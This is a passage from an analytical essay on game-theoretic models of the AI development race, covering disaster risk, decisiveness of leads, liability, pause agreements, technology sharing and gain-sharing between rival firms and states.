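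Polborn calculates the risk of disaster in the most cautious equilibrium, assuming that danger rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. Suppose there are two developers, and the gain from winning rather than losing safely is a tenth as large as the loss from disaster, which is an enmity of only about 0.09. The risk of disaster is then 7% if a technology 10% stronger than its rival wins 57% of the time, and 42% if it wins 95% of the time.

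The second figure is far higher than any in the break-even table for such low enmity. At any safer level, one developer could greatly improve its chance of winning by taking slightly more risk. The other would then do the same, which would cancel the advantage but leave the added risk. Each ends up worse off than if it had lost the race without a disaster.

A worse disaster does deter Polborn's developers, up to a point. If the disaster is ten times as bad relative to the prize, the two risks fall from 7% and 42% to about 0.7% and 7%. But if a slight technical advantage is decisive enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, however small the prize. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a few months might be decisive, and in Polborn's model the decisiveness of a small lead makes the race more dangerous than the value of the prize does.

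Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, which progresses at a steady rate. A leading firm that pauses therefore reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. Tan's model leaves out this possibility.

The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which is the likelihood of disaster per unit of time if both firms race. When the rate is low, racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria. When the rate is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always raced.

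In one numerical example, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1 and the hazard rate is 0.9. If two firms start level, future profits, measured in units of initial profit, are worth 0.40 to each if both keep to the pace of safety research and 0.34 if both race. But if a firm with a slight lead faces a rival that will race regardless, it gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. Neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even though each would be better off if both did.

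This is good evidence that a shared disaster can deter competitors who respond to each other, but weaker evidence about a contest for a decisive strategic advantage, because the model has no final victory. Its firms earn profits continuously, and one that falls behind can catch up. In the model, the more a firm gains from being ahead, the greater the hazard must be to rule out permanent racing.

### Companies that race at an expected loss

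Firms may race at a loss even when each can choose how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI.

If the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms shifts spending towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but firms keep racing. Dziuda explained why in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School (2026): a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be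 the one that wins."

This reasoning is close to Tan's, but here the loss-making race depends on the number of firms, and their safety choices change the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk that AGI proves disastrous reverses at the critical number of firms. With few competitors, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power could therefore raise the risk in an industry with few firms.

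In this model, unlike in Tan's, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect. The authors think this may explain why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development, since common rules would let each firm be more careful without falling behind.

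Polborn helped develop both models, but they differ on how the number of competitors affects risk. In his own model, risk is highest with two rivals, as long as the prize is worth less than avoiding disaster, because a small advantage is less likely to beat a larger number of rivals. The risk falls from 42% with two developers to 21% with 10. The two models represent different kinds of competition, so neither result gives a general rule for whether merging AI companies would make a race safer.

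### Making the first party pay

Tan proposes restoring deterrence by making the first party liable for an extra amount, K, if its AI causes a disaster. The second party would not owe this, so it would not cancel. The threshold for going first would become

V = (I + (1 − π)K) / ((1 − 2S)π).

The December 2025 version says that K must be at least S(I + (1 − π)D)/(1 − S) to close the suicide region. This cannot be right. When the winner takes everything, S is 0 and the formula requires no liability at all, although a liability of zero leaves the threshold at 1.25. To close the region, the new threshold must be at least as high as the one above which deployment is worth its expected cost. With S at 0, that means

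I + (1 − π)K ≥ I + (1 − π)D,

so K must be at least D. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25.

Tan's revised version replaces the faulty formula with the rule K = 2D. The extra D makes the first party account for the second party's loss as well as its own, which raises the threshold to the planner's 51.25. If the disaster also harmed people outside the race, liability should be even larger by the same reasoning.

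No court would be left to collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan would make developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not disaster followed. His equations, however, charge the developer only when disaster happens. A certain forfeit can be much smaller than a penalty charged only after a disaster. In the example, losing 40 for sure deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

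Even the smaller sum would be impossible to raise if D were the cost of losing everyone. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post 2D in that case, but argues that partial liability would still help, especially against disasters that people would survive. He also admits that a party expecting total dominance might accept forfeiting its deposit, so he would combine liability with sharing the gains. Rival states pose a further problem, because a government can impose a deposit on its own companies, but nobody has the power to impose one on both the United States and China.

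### Smaller disasters

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not stop a race, though some people expect such a Chernobyl for AI to shock governments into cooperating. His examples include a trading system that sets off a global financial crash and a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such an event might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought, but D has no effect on the decision to go first. A party that thought itself safer than its rival might even speed up. Tan makes an exception for an accident severe enough to bring about liability rules or an agreement to share the gains.

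An accident could also make both sides think AI is less likely to be safe, but in the model this would do little to deter them. If π, the probability that AI is safe, falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold for going first rises only from 1.25 to 2.5, still far below the value at which deployment would be worth the risk.

The prediction is much less reliable if an accident changes what each side expects the other to do. A government that sees the same event frighten its rival may start to think the rival would hold back, and a 10% chance of that is enough for the size of the disaster to affect the government's choice again. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard rate from 0.4 to 0.9 would also make lasting restraint possible where it had not been before, although both firms might still race.

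## Whether the leader or the party behind takes more risk

The break-even formula gives the most risk a party would accept, and that limit is higher for a party that is likely to win. The leader may still take less risk than the party behind, because a party well ahead might win without taking any, while a party behind may have no hope of winning unless it skips precautions.

The party behind also adds less risk of disaster by cutting corners. If only the winner deploys its AI, a party's carelessness leads to disaster only when that party wins. A party with a 90% chance of winning will probably deploy the less safe AI it built, while one with a 10% chance probably won't.

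### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this trade-off, and several later papers extend the model. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Payoffs are the same as in the break-even formula, so a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e.

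A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, a weak team can make up any gap by giving up a tenth of its safety, unless its rivals respond. If μ is 10, a weak team can't close most gaps even by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain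 and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. What matters is the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then what its victory would be worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gives up when these are equal:

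s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. The second team cuts its safety to 0.3 and still loses.

In this example, the leader would accept much more risk than it takes. A victory for the second team would carry a 70% risk of disaster and be worth only 0.15 to the leader, so the leader would accept a risk of up to 85% to prevent it. If its lead were 0.5, it would still accept up to 75%, but it could win without taking any risk. The amount of risk the second team is willing to take determines how much the leader takes, even though the second team never wins.

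When neither team has a lead, both abandon all precautions and disaster is certain. This happens at any enmity above zero, even if the teams barely mind losing to each other, which is hard to believe. The result follows from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin.

The remaining case is private information, in which each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team is probably ahead, so it can afford to be careful. The same balance of gain and cost gives

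s = c/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.25, and a team with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. Here it is the weak who gamble. The strongest team always wins, so a high risk of disaster requires all the teams to be weak. As long as μ is no more than en − e + 1, the overall risk is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

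The 2013 version has μⁿ where this formula has nμ, but the integral used to derive the formula gives nμ. The table shows the risk of disaster in all three cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

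The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has no special reason to gamble. When μ, which measures how much capability matters, is 1.5, it is about equally dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or to know everyone's. At a μ of 5, knowing everyone's is more dangerous, because two strong teams can still be close in capability, while two teams are rarely both weak enough to be reckless when each knows only its own.

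Adding teams usually raises the risk, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found in their model of firms. The exception is when teams have private information and μ is high. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

### How much a small lead decides

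Real research involves luck, and the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model for two states. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a higher score improves a state's chances:

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead in score)).

A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

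Luck makes a race between evenly matched states much less risky. When two states know that they are evenly matched, giving up a small amount of safety ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4. Winning instead of losing is again worth se, and the loss from reduced safety is ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. Equilibrium safety is therefore 2/(em), or complete safety if this is more than 1. At an enmity of 0.9, evenly matched states take no risk when m is 2, a 63% risk when m is 6 and an 89% risk when m is 20. As in Polborn's model, high decisiveness makes the race dangerous even when enmity is low. At an m of 20, an enmity of only 0.2 produces a 50% risk.

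Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the one behind gains little by cutting corners and the one ahead doesn't need to. States that learn they are close cut safety to get in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues give an example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, in which public information is more dangerous when m is above 6 and private information is more dangerous when m is below 6. When luck matters a lot, close rivals gain little from recklessness, but weak states that don't know where they stand still gamble, and luck lets them win more often.

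This weakens the case for secrecy. Even at the limit where luck disappears, the earlier formulas give a risk of just over 49% in both cases for these values, so openness adds almost no risk. Risk is still lowest when states don't know even their own capability, but no government can choose that for itself.

Fudenberg and Koh find another reason to favour openness. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes abandoning restraint more tempting. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once, so openness cannot help in this way. All these results concern what rivals know about each other's capabilities, and information about the danger itself can have different effects.

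Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with Cold War races. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch showed the American government that it had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. An American launch attempt failed in December, and another succeeded in January. This fits the prediction that close rivals hurry when they can see each other's progress.

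Their example of a state that wrongly thinks it is behind is less convincing. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the United States built more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The number of missiles also measures how fast a country was building, which is different from how much safety it gave up.

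Another optimistic assumption in the basic model is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a loser's tests or failed systems are dangerous too, each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness. In the first case in the table, with no information, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, the risk is 25%. If safety depended equally on both sides' precautions, each would choose half as much safety and the risk would rise to about 63%.

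### When the party behind gambles

Unlike these models, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows two states to wait for a safer technology, and this changes which position is most dangerous. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state at the third level can deploy without danger and is sure to win if it gets to go first.

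Suppose one state is at level two and the other at level one. The laggard can wait and hope to catch up, or it can deploy its crude technology now. Its choice depends on its enmity multiplied by the chance that the crude technology will end the race, in victory or disaster. When this product is high, the laggard takes the risk of deploying now. The race then becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. When the product is moderate, the laggard waits, and the race is more dangerous when the states are tied than when one is ahead. When the product is low enough, neither state deploys anything until it reaches the third level, which is safe.

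Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Two runners who are level may not dare to cheat if they are likely to be caught, and one who is far behind gives up. A runner who is behind but could still win by cheating is the one to worry about. The leader may respond to such a rival by taking more risk, hoping to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

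A tie can be safer here because each state has a fair chance of reaching the safe version first. The teams in Armstrong's model have no safe version to wait for, and the smallest advantage decides the contest. The more an AI developer fears that an equal rival could deploy a decisive system at any moment, the more its position resembles that of Armstrong's teams. Stafford and colleagues also focus on the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several, and two states that distrust each other might not reach it.

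Making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys while one is ahead of the other if the most powerful version available carries a risk above about 20%. If research reduces that risk below about 17%, both states use the most powerful version at every stage, and the overall danger rises. Further improvements then reduce it. A leader who shares a modest safety improvement could therefore tempt a cautious laggard to deploy a version that is still dangerous. This problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who might have used the dangerous version anyway.

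### An experiment with paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a game for money in which each ran a company racing against one other. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an expected total of nine. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

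The company with the most steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% group, for example, faced a 30% risk.

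Both of the study's main preregistered predictions failed. The researchers expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected a person's taste for gambling, measured by a choice among six lotteries, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not. The group with a 10% maximum risk, which they added after seeing the early results, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than the other two groups.

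People in the 90% group took more risk than they should have according to the theory. Of the four simple strategies the researchers modelled, only starting Safe and then copying the opponent is an equilibrium at that level of risk, and if everyone played it, no one would choose Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak and comes from analyses the researchers had not planned. In their fullest model, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% if both players had just chosen Safe. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the model leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is the opposite, and those ahead were more likely to choose it again. In a simpler model with a single effect of position for everyone, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe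 slightly more often, though not significantly. This may be because people who like the Unsafe option get ahead by using it. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether falling behind makes people reckless.

Players' choices were more clearly linked to the opponent's behaviour. In a model that controls for position and first choices, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that even this is an association and not a proven effect, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

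The game resembled a winner-take-all contest, since a loser kept fewer than 20 units in a nine-round race. But a setback hurt only the winner, so nobody had to fear a rival's disaster. Every participant had a competitor, so the experiment had no comparison group of people developing alone. The participants were individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, and they had no voters, shareholders or generals to answer to. The results are some evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but we can infer little from them about how a government would weigh a risk of extinction.

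Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The effect of being ahead or behind differed from model to model. Some models could recite the rules but could not reliably track the race or calculate expected payoffs, so their choices cannot replace a second experiment with people.

### Why a close race is often the worst

The party behind has the most reason to take risks when it dreads losing and could realistically win by cutting corners on safety. The leader has the most reason to do so when it faces such a rival and its lead is too small to stay ahead safely. Both situations are likely in a close race. If the party behind is much further back, taking risks probably won't let it win, so the leader can ignore it. The race may therefore become more dangerous when a party that had no real chance begins to catch up.

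Close races are less dangerous when luck matters a lot, when the rivals don't much mind losing to each other, or when both can wait for a safer system. The argument for racing assumes that most of these conditions don't hold. It assumes enmity is close to 1, and Aschenbrenner thinks a small lead could be decisive. Under those assumptions, a close race is about as dangerous as it can be in these models.

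They also make a safe lead very hard to get. In Armstrong's model with public information, the leader can be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. At an enmity of 1, that is a lead the rival could not close even by abandoning every precaution. A leader with a tenth of that lead is certain to win the race, but has a 90% chance of causing a disaster when it does. So even if step 5 of the argument is right and we are likely to win, the risk may still be large. To keep the risk small, a party needs a long lead and has to use it for safety.

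## When both sides would keep an agreement to slow down

An agreement to slow down could give both sides time for safety work without either needing a long lead. Each side will sign only if it prefers the agreement to a race, and will comply only if it prefers that to breaking the agreement while the other side complies. In a prisoner's dilemma the first condition holds and the second fails, while in a stag hunt both hold. The same two governments could be in either game, depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

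### The risk at which cheating stops paying

The simplest agreement is a pause in which neither side builds very powerful AI. Count life under the pause as 0, a safe victory as a gain of W and disaster as a loss of D. A side that breaks the pause and builds alone faces a probability p of disaster and otherwise wins, so building is worth

(1 − p)W − pD.

Keeping the pause is worth 0, so breaking it pays only if

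p < W / (W + D).

This limit is the crossover between the two games. It is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is 9 times as bad, and 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad.

If the other side is already building, each side does better to build too, at least if the danger is the same either way, because only a side that builds can win. Above the crossover, each side would build only if it expected the other to build, so the game is a stag hunt. Below it, each side would build even if the other paused, which usually makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. But if the risk is very low and losing isn't too bad, both sides may prefer a race to a pause, so they have no reason to agree to one.

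On the scale used for the break-even formula, where disaster is 0 and a party's own safe victory is 1, building alone is worth 1 − p. If the pause is worth v, the two options are equal when p is 1 − v, which is the crossover. A party with a crossover of 10% values the pause at 0.9, so it would choose to build only if its chance of a safe victory were above 90%. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will add centuries to human life might value the pause less and have a much higher crossover. A temporary pause is easier to keep than a permanent one in this respect, because much of what a party could gain by winning now may still be available later.

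The formula doesn't include enmity or the chance of winning a race, because a side that builds during a pause has no competitor, and nobody wins while both sides keep the pause. The leader and the laggard therefore have the same crossover if they value the outcomes alike. A side's chance of winning does affect how much a race is worth to it, but a race is never worth more than building alone. So a side above its crossover prefers the pause to a race, however likely it is to win.

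The formula assumes that the other side never notices the cheating and that a lone builder is sure to win. Both assumptions favor the cheater. If the other side noticed and started building too, cheating would lead to a race and be worth less. A secret project might also be more dangerous than an open one, so p should be the risk of building in secret.

### How much trust a pause needs

Above the crossover, punishment matters less than verification. A side that is confident the other has paused would be worse off if it cheated, even without punishment. But if it suspects the other is secretly building, it has a reason to build too.

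Each side can tolerate more suspicion that the other is cheating, and still keep the pause, when building is riskier. Suppose both sides value the pause at 0.9, have an enmity of 0.5 and would have an even chance of winning a race. If building carries an 11% risk of disaster, just above the crossover, each side keeps the pause only if it thinks the chance that the other is cheating is below about 4%. At a 20% risk the limit is 33%, and at a 30% risk it is 53%.

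Katzke and Futerman make the same point in general terms, arguing that verification can be far from perfect when both states greatly prefer mutual restraint to a race. With the stag hunt payoffs given earlier, which were chosen for illustration, a state would hold back unless it thought the other was at least 89% likely to race. But two governments that believed the risk was barely above the crossover would need almost perfect verification.

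Some AI executives talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to give these answers and then keep building.

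In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open with this exchange and ask why such firms fail to stop. In their model, developing the technology creates the danger, so stopping ends it, and a firm that stops can never restart. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if its rival does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past this point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. But if each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which both race until a disaster happens.

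They then add the possibility that a rival is of a type that never stops. If each firm thinks this is likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with a great deal of trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so that stopping immediately is no longer an equilibrium. It becomes one again only if detection is faster still. The model covers how a slowdown starts but not a secret breach later, because firms in it can't restart.

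### Why the models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a different condition because its model has no pause. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and it gets A while the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Each has an even chance of coming first if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

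Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger than this, the game is a stag hunt. Suppose A is 1, B is 0.5 and x is 20%. A country then gains 0.15 by accelerating alone, but the gain would disappear if acceleration added 17 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If B were 0.9, an extra 3 points would cancel the gain. Enmity matters because a country that holds back may still see its rival win, whereas nobody wins in a pause.

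Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma does involve a pause, since nobody builds superintelligence if both states hold back. They say both states would prefer that outcome as long as racing carries a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or the collapse of the winner's own political system. The crossover formula suggests that a non-negligible risk may not be enough. A 2% risk is not negligible, but it is below the crossover for a state that considers disaster 9 times as bad as winning is good.

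Their conclusion follows more easily from another of their assumptions, that states care above all about survival. If a state wants to win only to stop its rival from winning, it gains nothing from superintelligence while the rival holds back. W is then 0 and so is the crossover, which makes the game a stag hunt at any risk above zero. If a state also wants to dominate others, or to have the wealth and medicine that AI could bring, W is positive and the game could still be a prisoner's dilemma. Much of the dispute is therefore about what governments want from winning.

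*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single round between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other. Adding decisive "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Only an extension that includes cumulative dangers, such as misuse and misaligned AI, offers possible conditions for cooperation. This fits the crossover formula, in which D is 0 and the crossover is 100% when there is no shared danger.

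| Model | If both sides hold back | What restraint depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover formula | Nobody builds the AI | A risk above W/(W + D) |
| Abraham and colleagues | One country still develops AGI, but more safely | Added danger that costs more than (0.5 − x)(A − B) |
| Katzke and Futerman | Nobody builds superintelligence | Enough trust that the other state is holding back |
| Root | Both economies grow faster | Cumulative dangers that affect both countries |

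Abraham and colleagues also let their countries choose again whether to accelerate in every round until AGI arrives. Both can then agree to keep to the baseline, and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat works as long as both countries earn more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. They probably wouldn't, because better AI brings in revenue well before AGI. As AGI gets closer, the interim returns matter less, and the condition for keeping the agreement approaches the one for a single round. An agreement that holds easily while AGI seems distant might therefore fail just before AGI arrives.

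These conditions are simplest when both sides agree about the danger. If two governments' risk estimates fall on opposite sides of the crossover, they have different incentives to keep an agreement.

### A slowdown that someone will still win

Many proposed slowdowns would delay very powerful AI or make it safer without ruling it out. Someone would still win, so a party has to consider what the agreement does to its own chances. If the agreement carries a risk s of disaster and gives a party a chance u of winning, it is worth

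(1 − s)(1 − e(1 − u)).

The party prefers this to a race in which its chance of winning is w if the racing risk is above

1 − (1 − s)(1 − e(1 − u)) / (1 − e(1 − w)).

In one example, two parties have an enmity of 0.5, and one has an 80% chance of winning a race while the other has a 20% chance. An agreement would cut the risk of disaster to 5% but give each an even chance of winning later, which makes it worth 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, to each of them. A race without any danger would be worth 0.9 to the favourite, so the favourite refuses the agreement if it thinks the risk from racing is below about 21%. The outsider always accepts, because even a safe race would be worth only 0.6 to it.

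If the agreement preserves the favourite's 80% chance of winning, the favourite refuses only when the racing risk is below 5%. This limit is the same at any enmity, because the agreement doesn't change either side's chance of winning. If the agreement evens the odds, the favourite's limit rises with enmity, from 8% at an enmity of 0.1 to 36% at an enmity of 0.9.

The two parties can also agree on odds between these. The table shows the range of chances for the favourite that both would prefer to a race if the agreement carries a 5% risk and enmity is 0.5.

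| Risk of disaster in a race | Lowest chance the favourite accepts | Highest chance the outsider lets it have |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 86% |
| 15% | 61% | 93% |
| 20% | 52% | 99% |
| 30% | 33% | 100% |

A more dangerous race gives them more room to bargain. At a 30% racing risk, the outsider would rather accept certain defeat than compete.

After signing, either side might still do better by cheating. Suppose that a secret project would be certain to win if the other side kept to the agreement. When the agreement preserves the lead, it is worth 0.855 to the favourite and 0.57 to the outsider. The favourite would cheat if the secret project's risk were below 14.5%, and the outsider if it were below 43%. If the agreement evened the odds instead, both limits would be about 29%. So an agreement that preserves the lead is easier for the favourite to sign but gives the outsider much more reason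 to break it.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) simulates a pause in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and the leader keeps its six-month lead. In the simulation, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed and 27% after a 12-month pause. The starting figures are forecasters' judgements, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

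The benefit also depends on what the follower does after the leader finishes. A 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7% if all danger ends when the first country finishes. If the follower continues its own dangerous development, it is 79%, hardly better than in a race. An agreement that preserves the lead therefore also has to restrain the follower after the leader has won.

### Technology in exchange for restraint

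A leader might pay a laggard to stay out of the race, but a cash deal is hard to make credible. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't catch up. If it pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race.

In the preliminary draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leader share technology instead. In their model, two states make discoveries at random, and nobody knows how many it will take to reach transformative AI. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. The laggard agrees to stop its own research, and in return the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays constant, so the laggard could always resume the race if the leader stopped sharing.

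If the laggard stops experimenting and the leader shares its technology, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets better technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Neither needs to monitor the other perfectly. The laggard has already given up on being first, so it loses little if the leader hides some progress, and the leader can tolerate minor cheating by the laggard.

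When the rewards for coming first are high, the bargain may work only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept it when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather stop sharing, because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat. Raising the stakes can make a bargain possible, since a leader with more to lose will give up more to keep a close rival out of the race.

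Stafford and Trager take the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, although alliances with nuclear powers also explain some of that restraint. Critics of the treaty say civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons, and AI research may be even harder to divide into safe and dangerous parts.

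The main weakness of the bargain is that the laggard must accept losing. The leader keeps its final discovery, and after that the laggard's threat to resume racing has no effect. The laggard may accept this if the prize is a large commercial advantage. But a government that expects its rival's victory to be nearly as bad as disaster won't give up its chance of winning in exchange for better civilian technology.

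### Dividing the gains

Sharing the winner's gains can also make losing more acceptable. A windfall clause is a promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds one to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A simplified version, in which the winner pays the loser directly, shows the effect most clearly.

In an earlier example from that model, the enmity was 0.5 and the leader, with a lead of 0.3, ran a 40% risk of disaster. If the winner instead transfers 0.125 to the loser, and the loser gains as much as the winner gives up, winning safely is worth 0.875 and losing safely 0.625, which is equivalent to an enmity of about 0.29. The second team then has so little to gain by overtaking that the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.875 even though it gives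 away part of its prize, and the second team's rises from 0.3 to 0.625.

How much of the gains the winner must share depends on the model. Tan's model assumes that if one party waits, its rival deploys at once. With the figures used earlier, the loser would need to receive about 49% of the gains to keep the parties from racing at an expected loss.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that great powers should agree on how to divide resources before they know who will win. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of controlling 10,000 units of resources and otherwise end up with one. If both value every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give each 5,000.

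An even split remains better for both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. The total benefit of a deal is greatest at even odds and shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win, so both have a reason to agree early. This result assumes that governments value each additional unit of resources less than the last. If they valued every unit equally, the gamble would be worth slightly more than 5,000 units and they would gain nothing by splitting.

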